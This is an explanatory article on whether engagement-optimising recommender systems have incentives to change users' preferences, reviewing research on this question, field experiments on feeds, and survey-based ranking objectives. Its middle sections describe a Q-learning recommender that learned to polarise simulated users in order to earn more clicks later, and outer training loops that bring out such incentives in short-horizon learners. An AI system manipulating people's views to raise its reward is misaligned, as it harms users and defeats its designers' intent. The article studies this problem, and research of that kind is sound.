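Showing B to a user who doesn't yet like it loses 0.2 clicks, and each later showing gains 0.3 over A. The threshold of 0.4 is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, 0.2/0.5. Few people change their tastes after one video, so suppose the user needs n showings of B before the probability jumps. Showing B is then better if γⁿ is above 0.4, which requires γ above 0.83 for five showings and above 0.955 for twenty. A high discount factor rewards even very slow changes. With γ at 0.999, showing B would still be better if the change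 took 900 showings.

Changing the numbers can also remove the incentive without changing the diagram. If the user's interest in B rises only to 0.45, showing B ten times gets 4.35 clicks, fewer than showing A. The path from the display through the user's interest to the reward is still there, but the system no longer gains by using it.

A short-horizon recommender may end up showing B anyway, even though it has no incentive to change users' tastes. Most recommenders occasionally try items that don't look best, to gather data. Each user who gets B in one of these trials develops the taste for it, and once the system has recorded their new click rate, it shows them B from then on because they are now more likely to click it.

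### How the horizon affects the incentive

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general version of the result for Topic B in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They consider a system that can irreversibly switch a person from one set of preferences to another. As with clicks, the system's reward at each step depends on what the person wants at that step. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch. In the example, the average is 0.8 after the switch and 0.5 without it.

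A shorter horizon is not always safer, and the same paper gives clickbait as a counterexample. A misleading headline gets more clicks now but makes readers trust the service less later. A recommender that optimises only one step ahead therefore chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

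Clickbait also shows how two definitions of an incentive differ. Under the 2024 paper's definition, a system has an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes their preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. The one-step recommender meets this definition because it reliably makes people disillusioned. But it has no instrumental control incentive over their trust, as Everitt and colleagues define the term, because their disillusionment brings it no clicks. This second definition is meant to leave out side effects, so a designer who relied on it alone would approve a recommender that was certain to change its users, as long as the change didn't bring it more clicks.

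### A simulation in which the system learned to polarise users

The Topic B example assumes that the system can already predict how the user will react. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a system could learn such a strategy on its own. In this strategy, which they call user tampering, the system alters people's opinions early on so that later recommendations succeed more often.

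The diagram includes the user's reasons for clicking, which the system never observes directly. Imagine Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics next. The recommendations can change these interests, and the interests affect later clicks, so the path exists even though the system has no explicit model of anyone's opinions.

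Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system could increase its reward by affecting the user's hidden interests. They say a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. reallyeli proposed almost the same comparison.

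In the simulation, the system made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and got one point per click. There were five simulated users, who started with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
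| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Showing a left-wing user a right-wing post multiplied their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1. Likewise, showing a right-wing user a left-wing post made them more likely, on average, to click on right-wing posts. The probabilities could not rise above 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to the other side's posts made social media users more polarised, and they acknowledge that it is a great simplification.

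The researchers trained the system by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with a discount factor of 0.999. The state recorded how many posts from each source the system had shown and how many the user had clicked. They chose basic Q-learning over the "deep" version that industry uses because the basic version provably converges on the best policy. If a deep system had failed to tamper, it might simply have missed the best strategy.

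They then ran the trained system 10,000 times with each user. It followed a three-phase strategy with left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half showing left-wing posts to the users, who were now keener on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation's rule didn't allow the centrist to be polarised, and the system mostly showed that user what they already liked. The system followed the same three phases with users it had not encountered in training.

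The second phase makes the result convincing. A left-wing user had a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing post, against 30% or 40% for a left-wing post, so immediate clicks can't explain the choice. The strategy can still produce more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strong left user if nothing else changed. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise that user's click probability to the cap of 0.75, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 posts would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

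Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained system with a simple policy that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. The two earned similar rewards. They take this to show that the system converged on tampering even though policies that didn't exploit it did about as well. That may be too generous to the simple policy, because its ten random recommendations included about three from the opposing side, which polarised users a little and raised its later rewards. A comparison with a policy that never showed partisans the other side's posts would have better shown how much reward the tampering added.

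### When an outer loop brings out the incentive

The Q-learning system had a long horizon by design. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a short-horizon learner could end up behaving like a long-horizon one. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it later receives, for instance by changing its users or driving some of them away. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner does adopt it. In a short-horizon learner, the incentive may be present but is not supposed to be revealed.

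They built two very simple tests. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. Cooperating is like showing Topic B, because it gives up some reward now for a larger gain later. A learner that is meant to maximise only its immediate reward therefore passes the test by defecting, even though defecting usually implies bad behaviour.

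In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. The learner passes if it keeps predicting zero and fails if it makes a bad prediction now to get an easier task later.

Ordinary short-horizon learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to their settings. Many populations now failed, although the reward was unchanged and each learner still optimised only its immediate reward. Failures were more common when populations were larger and copying was more frequent.

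Cooperation emerged partly because the outer loop judged learners after several steps, by which time the cooperators had benefited from their earlier moves. But it also emerged when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so its current reward tends to be higher. A further experiment supports the first explanation. It replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over one or more steps, and this produced cooperation only when there was more than one step.

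Even without an outer loop, a short-horizon learner could fail. Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of zero mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This required a rather artificial start, with one invented memory of defecting and the previous move set to "cooperate". Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. Setting γ to zero is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a system ignores the future.

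The third experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click on. Whenever it put an article at the top, that type of user became more interested in similar articles. They also became more or less loyal to the service, depending on how much they liked the article. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

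With the outer loop, the predictions became accurate sooner, and the users' interests moved faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until only one type was left. Some of this would happen with any faster learner, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners selected by the outer loop changed their users more above 60% accuracy but less below it, perhaps because weak learners couldn't yet find the strategy. The experimenters had built some change in users into the environment, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop added to it.

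A company's A/B tests are an outer loop around the ranking model and can also favour versions that slowly change their users. The designer has to draw a second diagram for these tests, in which the decision is which version to keep and the reward is, for example, return visits over six weeks. That diagram contains a path from the decision to the reward through the user's state, even if the ranking model's diagram doesn't. Automatic tuning of the weights also needs such a diagram, as does any other process that selects on results gathered over time.

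The toy experiments probably exaggerate how strong this pressure is in a company. Population-based training copies the learners' internal parameters directly every few steps, while a company might compare fifty versions in a year. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and short intervals between copying to produce the effect in the prisoner's dilemma. But their learners had to find the strategy by chance, whereas product teams can deliberately devise and test habit-forming features.

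### From an incentive to actual behaviour

A system with an incentive to change its users may never act on it, because it lacks the data to notice that they are changing or never tries the sequence of items that would change them. Ward and colleagues distinguish an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what the best policies would gain, from intention, which concerns why an agent chose the policy it has. Everitt and colleagues add that a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is compared with others, and that whoever draws it must already know what affects what.

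The 2021 post's doubts about noise apply more to small services than to large ones. Suppose that showing a certain video raises a user's later click rate from 5.0% to 5.1%. By the usual rule of thumb for experiments, detecting this takes about 760,000 observations in each group. One user can't supply that many, but a large platform can easily get them by pooling data from millions of similar people. Working out which of hundreds of earlier videos caused the rise is much harder.

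The other doubt, that immediate clicks matter far more, is harder to dismiss. A video's effect on a user's behaviour next month is probably tiny compared with the difference in immediate clicks between a video they like and one they don't. But a feed often has to choose between dozens of videos with nearly the same chance of a click, and a small later benefit could then decide their order. This effect would be weaker than the one Russell describes and hard to notice from outside.

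Simulations can't settle whether an objective rewards changing real users, because simulated users react as the programmer told them to. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that such assumptions may limit how far the results apply to the real world. The result of the polarisation experiment depends mostly on one handwritten rule. If the rule had been that right-wing posts make left-wing users less partisan, and so less likely to click on left-wing posts, the same Q-learning system would have had an incentive to keep right-wing posts away from them. The experiment shows that a system can find and use the weakness assumed in the original rule if people have it. Measurements on real users are needed to find out whether they do, and how strongly a real feed acts on it.

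## Measuring what a feed does to the people who use it

A feed changes its users if it leads them to want, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. Nobody can observe how the same people would otherwise have turned out, so every study relies on a substitute, such as a chronological feed, a feed that researchers have rearranged, or a month without the service. Comparisons with these substitutes measure different effects, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

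### Five kinds of test

The most common test compares the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Researchers can randomly assign people to one or the other, or collect both feeds for the same people and ask them about each. A chronological feed still selects posts, though, and users may have found many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed.

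In a re-ranking experiment, volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear on screen and reorders, removes or adds some. This lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers, without asking the platform's permission. The extensions used so far work only on desktop computers, but most social media use is on phones.

Researchers can also pay people to give up a service for a few weeks. This measures the effect of the whole service, including friends, news and advertising, so it can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

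Automated test accounts measure what a platform shows its users. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers ran Twitter bots called drifters and varied the political leaning of the first sources they followed. Drifters that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with left-leaning sources moved towards the centre. Because a bot has no opinions to change, its feed shows what a person who behaved the same way would have seen, but not how they would have reacted.

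Audits of volunteers' feeds have a similar limit, because they describe what people saw or did without testing whether it changed them. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reports that for 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified posts by far-left friends by about 22%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares 715 X users' feeds with the users' stated values.

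Finally, a platform can keep a random group of users on an old or unranked version for months or years, as Twitter did with its unranked control group and Netflix with its frozen recommender. This is the best design for detecting slow changes, because it covers millions of people on all their devices. But the published results from those two groups are about what people saw and watched. The companies would also have had to ask users what they wanted to learn whether their preferences had changed.

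### Immediate reactions to ranked posts

The clearest evidence is about how people react to individual posts. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them.

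The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. An increase of 0.1 SD would move an average answer from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | not asked | −0.17 |
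| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers also felt slightly happier, sadder and more anxious after tweets from the ranked timeline. The last row, on political tweets, matters most for manipulation. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site, yet users said they wanted its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order. We would expect this if the ranking worked partly by exploiting impulses that people don't endorse, but it could also mean that people understate their appetite for political fights when a researcher asks.

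These are reactions to single tweets, which participants stopped to assess one by one. Milli and colleagues say the effects may not persist. Someone who thinks worse of Republicans immediately after reading an angry tweet may no longer do so a few hours later. They also point out that the chronological timeline may contain angrier tweets than it once did, because people have learned to write what the algorithm ranks highly.

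There is some evidence that social media affects people's general well-being. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and their well-being improved. But they gave up all of Facebook, so we can't tell whether ranking the feed differently would have helped.

### Political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram and X

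During the 2020 US election campaign, academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram with their owner, Meta. They gave some users a chronological feed and, in other experiments, removed reshared posts, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political advertising. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did change how much political content users saw, and it led them to use the platforms less.

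These results are good evidence that turning off ranking for up to three months does little to people's politics. They are weaker evidence that ranking never had an effect, because people it had already changed might not change back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

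| Outcome, in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% compared with 33%). Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effects. A small sample doesn't explain this, since three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment.

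A likely reason is that the algorithm affected whom people followed. It promoted posts by political activists and showed fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched than in those of people who hadn't. If ranked feeds had done the same to Facebook users before 2020, a chronological feed would still have shown them many posts from accounts the ranking had led them to follow.

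The asymmetry may also have arisen because the people who started on the chronological feed differed from the rest. They had chosen that feed, and they were older and better educated. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences didn't change the result, but the chronological users may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. The experiment also tested only indirectly whether changes in opinion last, because the researchers surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds and didn't switch the newly exposed group back.

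This may count as preference shift, because people came to rank policy issues differently, which is a change in what they want from government. Their party allegiance didn't change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identities. The experiment doesn't show that X gained from the shift. Engagement and conservative views both rose, but the feed could have caused each separately. To show that the objective rewarded the shift, researchers would need evidence that people clicked more because their opinions had changed.

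### What happens when researchers rearrange the feed

Re-ranking experiments give more direct evidence that the order of posts affects attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran one on X, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) and published in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension identified posts that expressed any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or partisan animosity, and for a week it showed participants either more or fewer of them. Seeing fewer reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) by about 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Milli and colleagues, it didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

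Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects would last longer and appear on other platforms. They enrolled 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers chose two of the rankers themselves and selected the other three through a competition.

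The table shows the effects on an index of affective polarisation and an index of people's experiences on the platforms, where a negative number means worse experiences. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation, SD | Experiences, SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
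| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
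| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined effect on polarisation is about 0.03 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, though this component wasn't significant at the 5% level on its own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of that rise. The comparison makes a very small effect sound large, but a platform could apply the same change to everyone and keep it running.

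The polarisation result is also less secure than the headline suggests. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. The estimate is 2.25 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). If the rankers had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about 2% of the time. A strict correction for ten outcomes lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which the fall in polarisation doesn't meet, although the worsening of people's experiences does. Still, all five estimates are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect.

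Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The extension recorded only about 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes of use a day on the three sites, so these are changes of roughly 7% to 11%. If X's ranking had already maximised time on the site, rearranging the feed should not have increased it. A designer therefore can't assume that every improvement for users will reduce engagement, or that a platform's existing feed is as engaging as it could be.

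The index of experiences was based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something bad for the world or been negatively affected. Stray and colleagues summarise its decline as an increase in reports of negative experiences. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline, perhaps because news is often unpleasant and because these rankers brought in posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues found no detectable change in well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

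These experiments show that a feed's content can affect political attitudes, but not that engagement ranking had made people more polarised in the first place, because every participant's feed was ranked. A ranker that quietly warms people's feelings towards their opponents also raises the problem of manipulation, because it is designed to change its users. The researchers told people in the recruitment survey that they would "make small changes to which content you see", and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical questions.

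The effect of changing a whole platform could be larger. The extension didn't affect phones, and participants' friends still posted and shared the same things. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists would have reason to write different posts, an effect that no experiment on a small share of users can measure.

### How many people a study needs

Small effects require very large studies. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people each. If they measure the outcome in standard deviations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the effect d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first requirement plus 0.84 for the second):

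d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect | Similar in size to | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.47 SD | Extra anger expressed in ranked tweets | about 70 |
| 0.12 SD | Shift in policy views on X | about 1,090 |
| 0.03 SD | Fall in polarisation from the five rankers | about 17,400 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. By this formula the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was far too small, with about 2,700 people in its control group and 7,000 across the five rankers. About half of them completed a later survey. The study compensated for this in two ways.

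First, it measured the same people repeatedly. Someone who strongly dislikes the other party in August will probably still dislike it in January, and these lasting differences between people are noise in a simple comparison. Researchers can remove much of it by comparing each person's change over time. If the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers is ρ, the required number becomes

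n ≈ 15.7 × 2(1 − ρ) / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 7,000 people per group instead of 17,400 if the correlation is 0.8, and about 3,500 if it is 0.9. Below 0.5, the method increases the number of people needed, because subtracting one noisy answer from another adds noise. Surveying people more than once after the change also helps, by averaging out some of the day-to-day variation in their answers.

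Second, Stray and colleagues combined the five rankers and compared them all with one control group, as they had said in advance they would. This reduced the standard error from 0.017–0.019 for individual rankers to 0.012. But the combined result is an average of five different treatments. Even with both methods, the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.027.

The same arithmetic helps interpret null results. The estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.04 SD to a rise of 0.03 SD. That rules out a large average effect of these rankers, but not a small one, or serious harm to a few people that barely changes the average.

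A platform can avoid most of these difficulties. With 100,000 users in each group, it can detect a change of about 0.013 standard deviations in a simple comparison.

### Habits, and a campaign that became training data

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) provides the best evidence that people use social media more than they would like. The researchers paid some smartphone users to cut back temporarily, and these people still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is habit-forming. The researchers also let people set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced it. People with perfect self-control wouldn't need such limits. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though this figure, unlike the two experimental results, depends on the model's assumptions.

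The experiment changed payments and limits but not the feeds, so it can't show how much of the habit is due to ranking. But it does show that bringing people back today makes them more likely to return next month, which is the kind of slow effect a long-horizon recommender could exploit.

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a recommender can strengthen a habit that the platform is publicly trying to weaken. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a spring 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

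The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the boost, and total use by 2.18%. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. People who never opened the app at night showed no change, as expected if the boost caused the increases.

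Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they would like more. The boost showed them one, many watched, and the system adjusted their feeds. In the following weeks, the platform recommended more games, anime and sports, which tend to appeal to the same people as celebrity videos, and less news and music. Live broadcasts, which this recommender doesn't select, gained no viewers. They call the process "forced exploration" because the campaign made the system show videos it would otherwise not have recommended.

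The increase in use is well established, since it comes from a large randomised experiment. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers couldn't observe the recommender's internal updates. After the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while that of games rose by 3.9%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people like celebrities. Perhaps the reminders kept some people watching on the first night, they got used to staying up, and the recommender adapted to this habit by showing them more of what people watch at 3 a.m.

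Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between users and videos. But they didn't measure users' welfare, and some of these viewers may have wanted to sleep instead of watching.

The experiment also matters for testing safeguards, because a warning, a reminder or a new filter changes what users do, and the recommender then trains on that behaviour. A designer who measures only the first week, or who tests the safeguard on a frozen copy of the system, will miss what the system learns afterwards. Ordinary A/B tests can also understate the effect, because the control group's recommender may be learning from the treated users' data.

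### Whether feeds change what people want for good

None of these studies demonstrates the whole sequence Russell described, in which a system changes people's preferences, the change lasts, and the system gets more engagement because of it. The X experiment comes closest on the first two points. It found changes in policy views and in whom people followed, along with indirect evidence that those changes last. The sleep-reminder experiment found a lasting increase in engagement but didn't measure preferences.

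Some evidence suggests that ranking does not easily change people's politics. Milli and colleagues note studies finding that people often reach extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many were already looking for such channels, although YouTube's recommendations had been widely suspected of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" to them. Experiments also found no detectable effect on party allegiance, and most found none on polarisation. These results are much weaker evidence about tastes in music, shopping or entertainment, which the studies hardly examined and where people may hold their preferences less firmly.

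A direct test would start by letting people choose from a varied menu that no recommender had arranged. Researchers would then randomly assign them to an engagement-maximising feed or an alternative for several months, move everyone to the same neutral feed, wait, and offer the menu again. A difference between the groups' choices would be evidence of a lasting preference shift. Researchers could also ask people whether they were glad of the change, and check whether those who changed most went on to engage more with the platform.

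Outside researchers can hardly afford to measure a feed's effects on its users. Stray and colleagues screened about 255,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. For a few weeks, they used nearly all the capacity of the American market research industry. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 completed the final survey. A test of lasting preferences would need another survey months later, and still fewer people would answer it.

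It is also hard to move everyone to a neutral feed, because participants would still follow the accounts they had found during the experiment and the platform would still hold the profile it had built of them. If they kept choosing angry political videos, their tastes might have changed, or the service might still be supplying such videos. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people new accounts for the final stage. A platform could do so more easily by resetting the profiles and follows of a random group of consenting users and checking whether they went back to the same content.

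## Choosing a target other than clicks

A company that ran such a test would have to rank feeds for months before the results came in, so its designers must choose an objective using the evidence they already have. Clicks and viewing time are the usual choice because every visit produces this data automatically. But people often click on and watch things they would rather have skipped.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how optimising engagement can hurt users even if the company only wants to make them happy. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest absent-mindedly empty a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest must love chips, and refills the bowl.

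### A user with two selves

In their model, two decision-makers share control of one user. "System 1" is impulsive. "System 2" is deliberate, and its judgement counts as the user's welfare. The user sees one item at a time:

- Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q.
- The user could be doing something else, worth W per item.
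- After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps scrolling, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the phases gives:

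expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if expected welfare is negative. The table shows the results for W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items the user wanted | Items the user viewed | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
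| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the moreishness of its content, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero welfare. As long as welfare is positive, making the content slightly more moreish lengthens the session, so the company keeps doing so until a visit is barely worthwhile. If it goes any further, the user quits, and the company sees a steady rise in engagement followed by its heaviest user deleting their account.

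Now suppose the company leaves p at zero and makes its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.947. The average session again grows from 10 items to 19, but welfare rises to 19 instead of falling to 1. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for both changes.

Maximising engagement can make users worse off even without exploiting impulse. If a video site replaces short tutorials with padded ones, so that v falls to 1.4 and q rises to 0.95, people watch 20 items instead of 10, but their welfare falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item. Maximising engagement works well where nothing is very moreish and all items are about equally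 valuable.

Companies can find out which situation they are in by asking people how they feel after a session and checking whether longer sessions leave them happier. Of the two services with 19-item sessions, in the one with better content, a 5-item session is worth 5 to the user and a 40-item session is worth 40. In the moreish one, both are worth 1 on average. A fairly small survey could reveal this difference.

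The model assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it explains how a feed can exploit impulses that users regret but not how a feed can change what users want.

### Asking people about a video

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of some videos, and users can tap satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou asks on only about 0.5% of video views, because the question interrupts people, and that users respond less than 2% of the time. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers.

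If engineers just add these answers to the training data, the far more numerous clicks and watch times determine almost everything the model learns. Kuaishou instead trains a small, separate set of parameters on the answers, alongside the main network. It then trains the main network to favour videos that this separate part predicts will satisfy people. The company now uses the system in its live service.

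Most companies that survey their users train a model to predict how the rest would have answered. YouTube had described its own model by 2019. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation.

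Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks a random sample of Facebook viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by Facebook's older rules and 63.2% of those identified by a model trained on the survey, so more than a third of the model's matches were still wrong. Facebook now moves videos up or down according to the model's predictions. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

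These are good results, but the model's inputs include the main ranker's predictions of what people will do, such as whether they will like or share the video. For people who haven't answered the survey, Facebook therefore still infers satisfaction largely from behaviour. If people keep watching a kind of video that disappoints them, the model needs enough survey answers about such videos to learn that they are unsatisfying.

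The answers also depend on who is asked and when. Kuaishou asks only people who have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses those who swiped away at once. It also asks during the video, when people may still be acting on impulse. Someone watching a series at 1 a.m. may be satisfied with the episode and regret it the next morning. Li and colleagues check their survey by showing that satisfied people also watch and interact more than usual. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey is most useful where its answers differ from what people's behaviour suggests.

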